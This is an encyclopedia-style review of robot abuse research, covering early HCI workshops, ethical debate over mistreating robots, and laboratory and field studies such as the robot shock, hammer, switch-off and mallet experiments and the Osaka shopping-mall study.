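# Robot abuse research: why people mistreat robots and whether it matters morally

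## How the mistreatment of robots became a research subject

Robot abuse research examines why people kick, insult, obstruct and break robots, and whether such behaviour is morally wrong. In one case, a drunk man assaulted Knightscope's K5 security robot in a parking lot in Mountain View, California. The field is small and grew out of human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how to design them. Its first workshop took place in 2005.

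In 2015, Dražen Brščić and colleagues, who observed children around a robot in an Osaka shopping mall, offered a working definition of robot abuse. It covers physical violence and persistently offensive behaviour, provided that they violate either the robot's role or its nature as something that resembles a person or an animal. Repeatedly blocking a delivery robot violates its role, while shouting obscenities at a robot with a face violates its human-like nature, even if the robot is undamaged. The definition does not require the robot to suffer, which matters because the word "abuse" ordinarily suggests a victim, and whether a robot can be one is disputed.

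Much of the research concerns social robots, which engineers build to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. Their software counterparts are conversational agents, or chatbots, which converse in ordinary language and have no body except, in some cases, an animated figure on a screen.

The early work draws on two psychological ideas. The first is the media equation, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's 1996 thesis that people treat computers and media much as they treat other people. The second is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human features, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. A person can be polite to a computer out of habit without believing that it has feelings, so the media equation does not require anthropomorphism. However, people are more likely to anthropomorphize machines that talk. De Angeli (2009) explained in *Ethical implications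 of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents* that because only humans hold conversations, people credit a talking machine with more agency than other machines, and sometimes with intentions and a personality.

A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. Such a being is called a moral patient, and others can wrong it. A car has no moral status, although smashing one may wrong its owner. Researchers also measure moral patiency, which *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (2021), a study of how people perceive social robots, defines as the extent to which an entity is an object of moral concern. Moral patiency in this sense depends on how people feel about the entity, and a crowd may pity a robot that has no inner life. The robots in the classic studies were simple machines.

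### The workshops of 2005 and 2006

On 12 September 2005, Antonella De Angeli of the University of Manchester, Sheryl Brahnam of Missouri State University and Peter Wallis of the University of Sheffield held a one-day workshop, "Abuse: the darker side of human-computer interaction", at the HCI conference INTERACT in Rome. In the call for papers for *Abuse* (2005), the organisers suggested three reasons why computers seem to bring out the worst in people. The first was that complex, badly designed interfaces cause errors and frustrate users. The second was that people respond socially to computers, as the media equation holds, and hostility is one social response. The third was that people lose their inhibitions when they deal with a different kind of information processor that they regard as inferior, in a relationship of master and slave.

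The organisers did not say how to tell these explanations apart, but each leads to different expectations. If frustration is the cause, abuse should follow breakdowns, and better design should make it rarer. If people are just being social, they should insult machines about as often as they insult each other, and for similar reasons. If people are less inhibited towards something they see as inferior, they should do things to machines that they would not do to a person in the same position. Testing that last explanation requires a human benchmark. *Robot Abuse* (Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues, 2005), one of the papers in Rome, had one because it repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim.

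*ABUSE*, a description of the workshop for the conference proceedings (De Angeli, 2005), reported anecdotal evidence that 20–30% of what people say to chatbots in public places is abusive. Users may only have been testing the machine's limits. The Turing test, in which a judge talks to a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which, may have encouraged this habit. The abuse might also wear off, since people abused each other much less after the early days of computer-mediated communication.

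At first, the subject was thus mostly verbal abuse of chatbots. The organisers compared traditional software to a hammer, which nobody expects to respond to abuse. They thought a virtual assistant was different because it had to take part in the games people play, some of which appeared to include abuse.

De Angeli brought data on this to Rome, together with Rollo Carpenter, the creator of Jabberwacky, a chatbot that had been online since 1997 and learned its lines from what users typed. *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities* (2005) draws on 146 conversations from a single day, 22 November 2004: all 103 with more than 20 user inputs and a random selection of shorter ones. De Angeli and Carpenter set aside ten that were mainly in languages other than English and analysed what users typed in the rest. Insulting or offensive terms made up about 10% of the word stems they examined. In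 14 conversations, roughly one in ten of those in English, the main topic was hard-core sex. Users called the program a liar 22 times, usually after it had given inconsistent answers. One user, who wanted to know its name, called it a slave and ordered it to reply.

De Angeli and Carpenter interpreted this as an exercise of power. In their view, users treated themselves as masters and the chatbot as a slave, so abuse might be the norm in this setting. The log is consistent with that interpretation, but also with others. The users were anonymous, and anonymous people abuse each other online too, but the study included no conversations between human strangers for comparison. Frustration explains calling an inconsistent program a liar at least as well as contempt does. Jabberwacky also provoked users to some extent. It sometimes answered taunts with taunts, and it often claimed to be human and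 accused the user of being a robot. The sample included every long conversation but only some of the short ones, so its percentages do not describe users in general.

In an earlier, smaller study, De Angeli and other colleagues had asked people to chat with a chatbot for a week and hand in their logs. The abuse was less frequent and less worrying than in the Jabberwacky conversations. People apparently restrain themselves when they know that a researcher will read what they type, which makes abuse difficult to study in a laboratory. De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) concluded from the Jabberwacky conversations, in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, that the media equation may need qualifying, because users treated a talking computer more as something between an object and a human than as a person.

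The Rome workshop also covered topics that have little to do with robots. *Dark Lancaster* (Dix, Gilleade and colleagues, 2005) described video games that frustrate players on purpose, interfaces that are deliberately hard to use, and a plan for angry virtual clients that staff in public offices could practise on.

Alan Dix of Lancaster University, the lead author of that paper, joined the three organisers for a second workshop, held in Montreal on 22 April 2006 at the HCI conference CHI. In their outline of the workshop, *Misuse and abuse of interactive technologies*, De Angeli, Brahnam and colleagues (2006) grouped verbal abuse of conversational agents with physical attacks on hardware and people's abuse of one another through computers. They hoped for designs "capable of protecting users and restraining disinhibited behaviors". In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) found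 the same concern for human interests on the workshops' website, though the motives behind some of the papers were less clear. Harris also noted that the workshops seem to have arisen independently of older HCI research on the moral standing of robots. In 2003, Batya Friedman and colleagues had analysed online discussions of AIBO, a robotic dog, and found that 12% of forum members said it had moral standing.

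Two journals took up the subject in 2008. Brahnam and De Angeli edited a special issue of *Interacting with Computers* on the abuse and misuse of social agents. Judging by the contents list at the National Library of the Netherlands, its empirical papers dealt with Jabberwacky, adolescents who talked to a female teaching agent, and users' reactions to agents in a game; robots appeared only in a debate on ethics. In December, a special section of *Interaction Studies* (volume 9, issue 3) included an article by Bartneck and Jun Hu on the abuse of robots and an essay on grief over computer crashes. In their call for papers, *Misuse And Abuse Of Interactive Technologies*, the section's guest editors asked whether abusing a computer is "truly a form of abuse", and how it differs from the abuse of people, flags, sacred objects and personal property. The comparison with flags is useful because a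 flag cannot suffer, yet many people think that burning one wrongs somebody.

### Whitby's call for action

The ethical debate in *Interacting with Computers* began with *Sometimes it's hard to be a robot* (2008), by Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex. Whitby expected robots to become widespread soon, particularly in homes, and drew on research finding that people can become very abusive towards computers and robots, particularly when they see them as human-like. He argued that designers therefore have to take an ethical stance on at least three questions. Is it acceptable to treat artefacts, especially human-like ones, in ways it would be unacceptable to treat humans? If so, how far may someone go in sexual or violent "abuse" of such an agent before others should censure that person? And is it ethical for designers to try to "design out" abusive behaviour by users?

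Whitby's question about censure assumes that people may treat artefacts in ways they may not treat humans. He evidently thought that this did not settle the matter, since someone can accept that an owner may kick a robot and still think that the owner's conduct deserves blame beyond some point. His question about designers also has to be answered before any engineering begins. A robot that stops working for a violent owner restricts what people may do with their own property in their own homes, and a designer needs to justify that restriction. De Angeli's summary of the article a year later shifts the emphasis. In her version, society has already judged robot abuse unacceptable and asks what norms should protect artificial agents, while the design question is how to prevent the abuse.

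Whitby wanted the professions to amend their codes of conduct "as a matter of urgency"; De Angeli mentions the codes of the British Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery. She reports that Whitby thought this urgent because violence towards human-looking artefacts may desensitise the people who commit it. This argument does not depend on robots feeling anything, but it does depend on the desensitisation being real, and De Angeli points out that the same claim about violent video games is disputed.

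Later studies bear only indirectly on the premise about human-likeness, because their participants watched robots being mistreated and did not mistreat them. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 participants videos of physical mistreatment of a spider-like robot, a two-footed robot and a humanoid. How human the robot looked determined whether viewers extended moral consideration to it, while their moral outlook shaped how they reasoned about it. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants often responded to the mistreatment of a six-legged robot by assessing its technical capabilities. With a two-footed robot, they condemned the people who mistreated it. A four-legged, animal-like robot drew empathy mixed with moral disgust, so a robot need not resemble a human to evoke a moral response. These findings support the view that people see abuse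 of lifelike machines as an ethical matter. Whitby's premise was about abusers, however, and sympathy for a human-like robot might just as well restrain them.

### The replies of Dix and Thimbleby

Dix welcomed Whitby's article, and thought that people have to draw distinctions about nearly human machines that they don't have to draw about stones, cars or even animals. In his reply, he sorted the discussion by four actors: the person who behaves badly, the robot or agent, human third parties, and the robot's designer. Whitby starts with a person who acts badly towards a robot. Dix observed that the moral question is then largely whether this harms third parties, directly or indirectly, and whether anyone should prevent it. The designer enters the discussion towards the end, because a design may affect users or third parties in ways that people judge wrong.

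This argument doesn't settle any of Whitby's questions, but it clarifies what would answer them. If abusing robots is wrong because it harms third parties, then private abuse that doesn't change how the abuser treats others is not wrong for that reason, and someone has to find out how common such abuse is. The argument hardly addresses whether a robot could itself be a moral patient, so that question remains open.

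Dix also made his own argument, which De Angeli summarises. He drew on the Christian precept to love one's neighbour and considered good effects as well as harms. Artificial pets, for instance, may help children learn to care for others. Dix argued that if agents can strengthen good qualities in this way, agents that encourage bad behaviour will damage our moral sense. This inference is plausible but not secure. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a child might learn tenderness from a robot dog even if an adult doesn't learn cruelty from kicking one.

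In his reply, *Robot ethics? Not yet*, Harold Thimbleby (2008) rejected the project as it stood. He wrote that science fiction portrays robots as human, whereas real robots are machines, even if they fly, swim and play chess far better than people do. He therefore saw any ethics for robots as a seductive mixture of fiction and reality. He argued that rational discussion first needs a rigorous framework for reasoning about the issues, including a way to find flaws in the framework itself. De Angeli gives further arguments for this side. On this view, robotics had not yet widened the range of social consequences enough to merit special treatment, so the professional codes could stay as they were. Worry about robot abuse seemed sentimental compared with concern about environmental damage or the national cost of people not wearing seat belts. Some rough treatment, such as extreme testing in robot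 combat, was even considered good because engineers learn from it.

The fact that robots are machines counts against the view that the robots of 2008 were moral patients. It does not weaken Whitby's argument from desensitisation, which is about the effects on people, who can respond to a machine's human appearance while knowing what it is. The comparison with seat belts is about priorities, and a small wrong is still wrong when larger ones exist. Thimbleby's demand for rigour is a stronger objection, because Whitby wanted professional bodies to change their rules urgently, and that would require better support for the desensitisation claim than a disputed analogy with video games.

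De Angeli argued that the ethics of abusing agents depends on whether the abuse may eventually harm the user, and she believed that the risk was real. Her example was sexual harassment, which appeared to be frequent wherever a conversational agent had a female body. Designers gave more attention to making female agents attractive and realistic, and she suspected that such agents could slow the decline of sexist stereotypes and harm real women online.

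## What people do to robots in the laboratory

While Whitby and his critics debated whether abusing robots was wrong, Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology were testing how far people would go in abusing them. They modelled the experiment they presented in Rome in 2005 on Milgram's. In the early 1960s, Milgram had asked volunteers to teach a man word pairs and to give him a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Bartneck and his colleagues copied Milgram's "Proximity" version, in which teacher and learner sat in the same room, but used a robot as the learner.

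### The shock experiment

The 20 participants were students or employees of the university. Each sat at a table facing a robot that could show emotions on its face and shake its arms. Cables connected the robot to a console where the participant set the voltage. The experimenter said that the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. The participant had to teach the robot 20 word combinations, give it a shock for every mistake, raise the voltage by 15 volts each time, and carry on even if the robot refused.

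As the voltage rose, the robot's movements became more intense and a loudspeaker played lines based on Milgram's script. The robot's synthesised voice begged the participant to stop, complained that its circuits could not handle the voltage, and said that the shocks hurt. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter, who stayed in the room, urged them up to three times to continue. The session ended when the participant still refused to continue after this urging or reached 450 volts.

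All 20 participants went up to 450 volts when shocking the robot. In Milgram's Proximity condition, only 40% did, and the mean final shock was 315 volts. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other people, and that this is a limit of the media equation.

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but factors other than the robot could have caused it. The researchers ran no group with a human learner, which would have been difficult to justify ethically, and instead compared their results with Milgram's. The degrees of freedom of their test (1 and 58) imply that they compared their 20 participants with 40 of his. The two groups therefore differed in country, decade and laboratory, as well as in whether the learner was a robot or a human. The participants in the robot study were also staff and students of a technical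 university, who may have been unusually willing to trust a colleague's equipment.

Another problem is that every participant scored the maximum of 450 volts, so the scores could not distinguish someone who gave the last shock miserably, after three urgings, from someone who would happily have gone further. Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, acknowledged this ceiling effect and wrote more cautiously that the media equation "may" have its limits. They also reported that participants showed compassion for the robot but always continued when the experimenter urged them to. The experiment therefore could not separate willingness to abuse the robot from obedience to the experimenter.

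The experiment also did not establish what the participants believed. A participant who was sure that the robot could not feel pain had little reason to stop, while Milgram's volunteers had good reason to think that they were hurting a man. The experiment shows only that people will give a robot the maximum shock when a researcher insists, though it is plausible that they worry less about robots than about people.

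A virtual-reality version by Mel Slater and colleagues (2006) allows a fairer comparison between people who could see the learner and people who could not, because both groups belonged to the same study. According to a correction that Bartneck and Hu added to their article, 17 of the 23 participants who could see the virtual learner gave the highest shock, as did everyone in the group that could not see it. Participants knew that the learner was not real, yet six of those who could see it did not give the highest shock, so knowing that a victim is artificial evidently does not remove all reluctance.

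### The hammer experiment

Bartneck next wanted an act more extreme than a shock. In *Killing a robot* (2006), he reasoned that people who have the owner's permission to destroy a robot should hesitate if they regard it as alive, but not if they regard it as a machine. He planned to test 40 participants, but he and Hu had run out of robots after testing 25 industrial design students.

The robot was a Crawling Microbug, a cheap device that moves towards light. In the "smart" condition both light sensors were at their highest sensitivity, so the robot followed a flashlight easily. In the "stupid" condition one sensor was at its lowest, so the robot veered to one side. Each student guided it with a flashlight for three minutes while a computer supposedly judged whether it had evolved enough intelligence. The verdict was always that it had not. The experimenter then handed the student a hammer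 and said the student must kill the robot, because otherwise it might pass on its genes to the next generation. The robot counted as dead once it stopped moving and its lights went out. Three refusals in a row would have ended the session, but all 25 robots were damaged.

The stupid robot received about three times as many hits as the smart one (p = .045; if the setting had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4.5% of the time). Bartneck and Hu also graded the level of destruction, from scratches to near-total ruin, but it did not differ significantly between the two robots (p = .625). The number of hits did not correlate significantly with the number of pieces the robot broke into.

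A p-value just under the usual threshold of .05, for one of several outcomes in a small sample, is weak evidence. Bartneck and Hu described their results as more an indication than solid proof. They also added gender as a second factor during the experiment, after noticing that women seemed to destroy the robots differently, which split the sample into four small groups. Their table of group sizes adds up to 22 people, although the study had 25. It lists six men in each condition, but the study had 15 men, and another table lists 14 students in the smart condition, so that group probably had nine men. The error seems confined to the table, since the degrees of freedom in the analysis fit 25 participants.

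Even a robust difference in the number of hits would be hard to interpret. Students had to keep hitting until the robot was dead, so the count depended partly on their aim and strength. Bartneck and Hu had the impression that the women found the hammer harder to handle. On video, some students hit the robot with gradually increasing force, perhaps to kill it with as little damage as possible. Others struck a single hard blow, which may have been a "mercy kill" to prevent suffering. Either a low or a high count could therefore reflect sympathy or brutality. Students may also have held back with the smart robot because it looked more expensive.

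Hesitation would have tested Bartneck's prediction more directly, but a camera malfunction left two thirds of the recordings without sound, so the researchers could not measure how long students hesitated or count how often the experimenter had to encourage them. In the few usable videos, almost everyone giggled or laughed while killing the robot. Bartneck and Hu compared this to the nervous laughter of Milgram's volunteers and saw it as a sign of a real dilemma. The laughter may also have been amusement at an absurd instruction, although some students were clearly uncomfortable. One called the robot innocent, and another said, "This is inhumane!" Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) later conceded in *The morality of abusing a robot* that the experiment may have measured obedience rather than abuse, and that the results might not apply to more advanced robots.

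### Switching a robot off

In 2007, Bartneck and other colleagues studied a less destructive act, switching a robot off. As IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* recounts, participants spent about eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with a robot called iCat. The robot gave either good or bad suggestions, in either an agreeable or an insistent manner. A voice on an intercom then told the participant to switch it off, which would erase its memory and personality forever. The robot immediately begged to stay on, and the participants received no further instructions.

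Participants hesitated for an average of 34.5 seconds before switching off the intelligent, agreeable robot and 11.8 seconds before switching off the unintelligent, disagreeable one. Bartneck and his colleagues argued that switching off a robot would not matter to people unless they saw it as alive to some degree. People may also hesitate because they are reluctant to discard a useful partner or delete something they cannot recover. All the robots begged, so the experiment could not show whether begging made a difference.

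In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions about their preferences. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. An experimenter in another room controlled it throughout. Afterwards, a voice over the loudspeakers told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot then protested that it was scared that "it will not brighten up again".

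Of the 43 participants who heard the protest, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The robot's sociability did not significantly affect this choice. Of the 14 who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for the robot and six said they did not want to act against its will. Other reasons, such as curiosity about what it would do next or fear of making a mistake, had little to do with the robot's welfare.

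This is better evidence than the shock experiment. Horstmann and colleagues randomly assigned people to a protesting or a silent robot, ran both groups in the same laboratory, and did not urge anyone to do anything. Even so, 30 of the 43 people with the protesting robot switched it off after it begged them not to. Some may not have felt entirely free to choose, since participants on average rated the invitation to switch it off about midway between a request and a free choice.

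People hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a strictly task-focused robot protested. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the longest hesitation when a sociable robot protested, but that average was 6.2 seconds. With a silent robot, the averages were between four and just over five seconds. The researchers suggested that an emotional outburst from a machine-like robot confused people, who needed time to make sense of it. If so, a long pause can reflect confusion rather than sympathy. The times also exclude the most reluctant participants, those who spared the robot.

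### What hesitation measures

Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people directly why they had hesitated. In their experiment, 84 adults in Glasgow spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 cm tall. They drew the robot, watched it mime, and answered its questions for a shopping list. The experimenter then gave them safety goggles and a metal mallet, said that the robot was designed to break safely, and asked them to hit it hard on the head. If they stood up to do it, the experimenter told them they didn't have to. If they protested, the experimenter said it was just part of the experiment, and a third protest counted as a refusal.

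Only three people refused, and 75 of the 84 hesitated for less than 25 seconds, but the interviews suggest that many were reluctant. In 37 of the 65 interviews that Riddoch and Cross analysed, participants said they had not wanted to hit the robot but had thought it an essential part of the experiment. Thirty-one were relieved when the experimenter stopped them.

Their reasons for hesitating varied. Thirty needed time to take in the instruction, 25 were worried about the cost, and 18 were distracted by the mallet, which some had expected to be plastic. Six wondered whether it was a joke. Seven used the time to work out how to do the most damage, so a long pause did not always indicate reluctance to harm the robot. Sympathy also played a part, with 16 people feeling some connection to the robot and 33 describing it as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel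 pain. Riddoch and Cross also cite an experiment by Kate Darling and colleagues, in which people with more empathic concern hesitated longer before striking a robot bug.

In interviews, people may make up reasons afterwards, or exaggerate their reluctance once they know the request was a test. But their accounts differ so much that we cannot tell from hesitation alone whether someone sees a robot as alive. Sympathy may account for some of the 34.5-second hesitation in the 2007 study, but nobody can say how much.

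### How onlookers react

Advanced robots are expensive to break, and ethics boards may object to experiments in which people have to abuse them. Many researchers therefore show participants films of abuse. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2012), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues used videos of Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot. Viewers were more physiologically aroused while watching someone torture it than while watching a friendly interaction. After the torture video, they also reported more negative feelings and expressed concern for the robot. Spending ten minutes with a Pleo beforehand made no difference.

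In a follow-up, *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots* (2013), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 people as they watched videos of a human, a robot and an inanimate object being treated affectionately or violently. Violence towards the human and the robot produced similar activity in limbic structures, which are involved in emotion. But when the researchers compared only the violent videos, the activity suggested more concern for the human, according to W24's *Humans feel empathy for robots* (2013). The sample was very small, and similar brain activity doesn't mean that viewers believed the robot was suffering, since violence can upset people even when they know it is fictional.

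Bartneck and Keijsers more directly compared moral judgements about the abuse of humans and robots. A film studio had made a video of people tormenting a humanoid robot by filming an actor and then replacing the actor with a computer-generated robot. The researchers obtained both versions, so they could show the same abuse with either a human or a robot victim. Participants watched one version in 14 clips, followed by two more in which the victim fought back, and rated the behaviour from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required).

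The 127 participants in the main analysis rated the abuse at 2.40 when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not significant (p = .275), but that does not prove that people judge the two alike. Bartneck and Keijsers excluded 39 people who found the footage unrealistic or had seen it before, and who were less inclined to anthropomorphise. With everyone included, abusing the robot seemed slightly more acceptable than abusing the human, but the difference was still not significant (p = .076). The participants also had no information about whether the robot could feel pain.

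Participants rated abuse of the human and the robot similarly, but they rated fighting back significantly more favourably when the human did it (3.74) than when the robot did (2.99), because they considered the robot's response more abusive. Bartneck and Keijsers argue that people who simply object to violence would have judged both victims' retaliation the same way, so the similar ratings for abuse must come from seeing the robot as human-like. But then one would expect participants to grant the robot a human's right to self-defence as well. Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may think of robots somewhat as they think of animals, which deserve protection from harm but not autonomy. They also consider a simpler explanation, that a violent robot is frightening.

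### Human likeness in the recent video studies

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (October 2025) and the January 2026 study by Yang and colleagues appear to share one sample, so they do not count as independent confirmation. Both report 201 participants with the same average age and average anger. Each participant saw only one of the three robots, for about 35 seconds. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, average anger was 3.04 for the spider-like robot, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Participants found the two-legged robot the eeriest, but this evidently did not stop them from objecting to its treatment. Software that analysed their faces through webcams also detected the most anger among those who watched this robot.

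It is less clear that human likeness caused the anger. In the spider video someone pulled off the robot's legs one by one, whereas in the others people laughed at the robots, kicked them and pushed them over. Viewers may have been reacting to the bullying instead. They also did not rate the humanoid as significantly more human-like than the two-legged robot, so the study in effect compares one mechanical-looking robot with the other two. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* describes the third robot both as fully humanoid and as four-legged and animal-like. Yang and colleagues identify it as the Unitree G1, a humanoid, so the reactions to it are poor evidence about robots shaped like animals.

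The statistical interaction between moral outlook and type of robot was not significant, so Yang and colleagues' conclusion about moral outlook rests on their reading of written answers. The answers do show that people's feelings can differ from their moral judgements. One viewer of the spider video wrote, "It is morally acceptable, I still felt hurt seeing it."

### Why people condemn abuse but comply

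Condemning robot abuse on video and carrying it out in a laboratory are not necessarily inconsistent, because the situations differ. The films show people tormenting a robot for no good reason, and viewers lose nothing by disapproving. In the laboratory, a researcher who appears to own the robot permits the abuse and gives a scientific reason for it. One participant in the mallet study reasoned that the experiment and the robot both belonged to the experimenter. Another would have refused the same request in someone's home, where there would have been no reason for it.

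People also direct much of their condemnation at the abuser's character. Some of Yang and colleagues' participants said kicking a robot reflects badly on the person who does it, even though they thought the robot had no feelings. Someone who follows an experimenter's instructions can share this view without feeling like a bully, because the cruelty was not their idea. People who disapprove of abuse also may not try to stop it. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* (Chin, Haring and Kim, 2023) cites a study in which people considered it wrong to bully either humans or robots but were less likely to intervene for a robot.

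Permission and purpose don't explain everything. The 37 people in the mallet study who did not want to hit the robot had heard the experimenter's reasons, and most of them stood up anyway. Some said they did not want to spoil the research, and one did not want to be rude. Social pressure like this probably explains part of the difference between the shock experiment, in which everyone obeyed after repeated urging, and the 2018 study, in which 30% of those who heard the robot's protest left it on. The robots and acts also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would use the same robot and act, and vary only how hard the experimenter insists.

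## Abuse in public places and attempts to prevent it

In the obedience experiments, a researcher told people to mistreat the robot. Nobody gives such instructions in public places, so people's behavior there is better evidence of how they choose to treat robots.

### The Osaka shopping mall

The best-known field study is *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), by Dražen Brščić, Hiroyuki Kidokoro, Yoshitaka Suehiro and Takayuki Kanda. They had a Robovie 2, a humanoid robot with a wheeled base, patrol a shopping complex in Osaka. An operator controlled it remotely, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. The researchers counted three types of behaviour as abuse: persistently blocking the robot's way, saying abusive things to it, and physical violence. A related paper, quoted in Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus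 (slightly bigger) Robots*, describes violence that included kicking, punching and bending the joints of the robot's arm and head.

Of 185 interactions between children and the robot, 19 (about one in ten) were abusive. This fits Kanda's later remark, in *Moral interaction for social robots* (2023), that most users receive such robots well but some bully them. Abusive interactions lasted 238 seconds on average, compared with 40 seconds for the others, and more other children were nearby (4.9 compared with 2.1). Parents were nearby in 21% of the abusive interactions and 55% of the rest.

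Supervision may explain why abuse was less common when parents were present, either because children behave better when watched or because parents call them away before a game turns rough. Abusive interactions lasted longer partly because of how abuse was defined, since a child has to stay for a while to block a robot persistently.

The researchers used these data to build a statistical model of abuse. It estimates the probability of abuse, p, from the number of other children present, n, and the length of the interaction in seconds, t:

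p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.5935n + 0.003218t − 3.084)))

The expression in the inner brackets is a risk score, and the rest of the formula converts it into a probability. For a child who has been with the robot for 30 seconds while three other children are present, the score is −1.21 and the probability of abuse is 0.23. With one other child present, the probability is 0.084 after 30 seconds and 0.136 after 200 seconds. (The paper prints 0.048 for the 30-second case, which is the value for a child who is alone.) One more child raises the score as much as three more minutes do, so in a short encounter the number of other children affects the risk far more than time does. However, the model is based on only 19 abusive episodes, and its exact weights are uncertain.

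Brščić and his colleagues then combined the model with a simulator of pedestrian behaviour. This let the robot predict when abuse was likely and leave before it began, for example by moving to a busier part of the mall. In a field test, 1 of 26 children abused the robot when it used this escape planner, compared with 7 of 31 when it did not.

The paper reports a chi-squared test with a p-value below .05. That test is unreliable for such small counts, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about .06. One more case of abuse in the planner group would have raised the chi-squared p-value to about .12. Both tests also assume that each child acts independently, which is doubtful because abuse is much more common in groups. The planner probably helped, but the evidence is weak.

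Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that a robot that escapes to somewhere safer has to interrupt its task, so the children have still disrupted its work.

### What children believe about the robot

Tatsuya Nomura, Kanda and colleagues asked children why they had abused a robot in a shopping mall. They approached only children whose abuse was serious and included physical contact, and in 13 days they obtained 23 valid interviews with children aged five to nine. Most were curious about the robot's reactions or enjoyed abusing it, and some were imitating other children. Most considered the robot human-like, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing to it.

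Seeing robots as objects therefore does not fully explain why children abuse them. But a child may think that a robot notices a punch without thinking that the punch hurts. The researchers also did not interview children who had left the robot alone, so the study cannot show whether abusers hold unusual beliefs about robots. Children may also give whatever answer sounds least bad when an adult questions them just after they misbehave.

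Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) questioned 90 older children in much more detail in a laboratory study, *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*. There were 30 children each aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with a Robovie, which talked about coral, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. An experimenter then interrupted the game and told the robot to go into a closet because nobody needed it any more. The robot objected that this was unfair, that the experimenter had hurt its feelings, and that it was scared of the dark. The researchers had scripted the whole interaction and secretly controlled the robot, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that a person at a computer was controlling it.

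In interviews afterwards, 60% of the children said that Robovie had feelings and 77% said that it could be their friend. 54% thought it was wrong to put the robot in the closet, while 98% thought it would be wrong to do this to a person and all of them thought it was fine to do it to a broom. Kahn and his colleagues also applied a stricter test of moral reasoning, which required a child to condemn the act, even in a country where it was customary, and to give a reason such as fairness or harm. On this test, 31% passed for the robot and 74% for a person. The children's concern also had limits, since only 14% denied that someone could own Robovie.

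In the study by Kahn and his colleagues, the oldest children were the least concerned about the robot, which counts against the idea that children become kinder to robots as they grow up. Only 37% of the 15-year-olds objected to putting it in the closet, compared with 57% of the 9-year-olds and 70% of the 12-year-olds. The two studies differ in more important ways than age. The researchers designed Kahn's session to build a relationship with the robot, and 94% of the children hugged it when it asked. An adult then mistreated it, and the children only had to judge. In the mall, the children barely knew the robot, were often in a group, and mistreated it themselves, as a game.

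Children sometimes mistreat a robot even when they believe it minds. In a 2024 study by Nishiwaki and colleagues, one child who had blocked a robot's path said, "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity".

### Misconduct by adults

Most field reports of robot abuse concern children, but *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024) provides some evidence about adults. The study tested whether people distrust offers that are too generous. A Nao robot, 58 cm tall, stood on a table at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and offered passers-by a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. In other sessions a man in his twenties made the same offers. The passers-by did not know they were in a study, and an experimenter sitting nearby secretly operated the robot.

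Twenty-one people took cookies from the robot without waiting for it to offer them one. Nine touched it uninvited, and eight of these repeatedly pressed its power button. Nobody did anything comparable to the man. When the robot responded with lines such as "Do not touch me", two people quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until experimenters had to intervene.

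Lebrun and his colleagues classed both the stealing and the touching as abuse. Taking a free cookie too early is bad manners at most, but repeatedly trying to switch off a robot that tells you to stop fits the definition of robot abuse quite well. The comparison with the man doesn't isolate the effect of being a robot, because he was also much bigger, less of a novelty, and able to recognise a thief or object in ways nobody would find funny. People were also far more likely to ignore the robot (388 did) than the man (17 did), and this milder rudeness was much more common than abuse.

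### Words and withdrawal

Whitby asked whether designers should try to "design out" abuse. This has proved difficult. Someone could supervise the robot and step in, but that often defeats the purpose of having one. Asking people to stop does not work well. Nishiwaki and colleagues report that polite, emotional and strong words all had little effect in the earlier work with children, and that attempts to provoke pity also failed.

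This may be because, as the interviews suggest, children bother a robot to see how it reacts, and a protest gives them the reaction they want. The amused students at the cookie stand responded in the same way. If so, the robot would do better to react in a boring way.

Shelly, a tortoise-shaped robot that Hyunjin Ku and colleagues described in *Designing Shelly* (2018), works roughly this way. When children stroke its shell, it wiggles its head and limbs and lights up in different colours. If a child hits it, it pulls its head and limbs into the shell and stops interacting, for 14 seconds according to Digital Trends. Ku and her colleagues found that a suitable hiding time reduced abuse while keeping the children engaged. A very short pause would hardly be a penalty, and a long one would presumably make the children leave.

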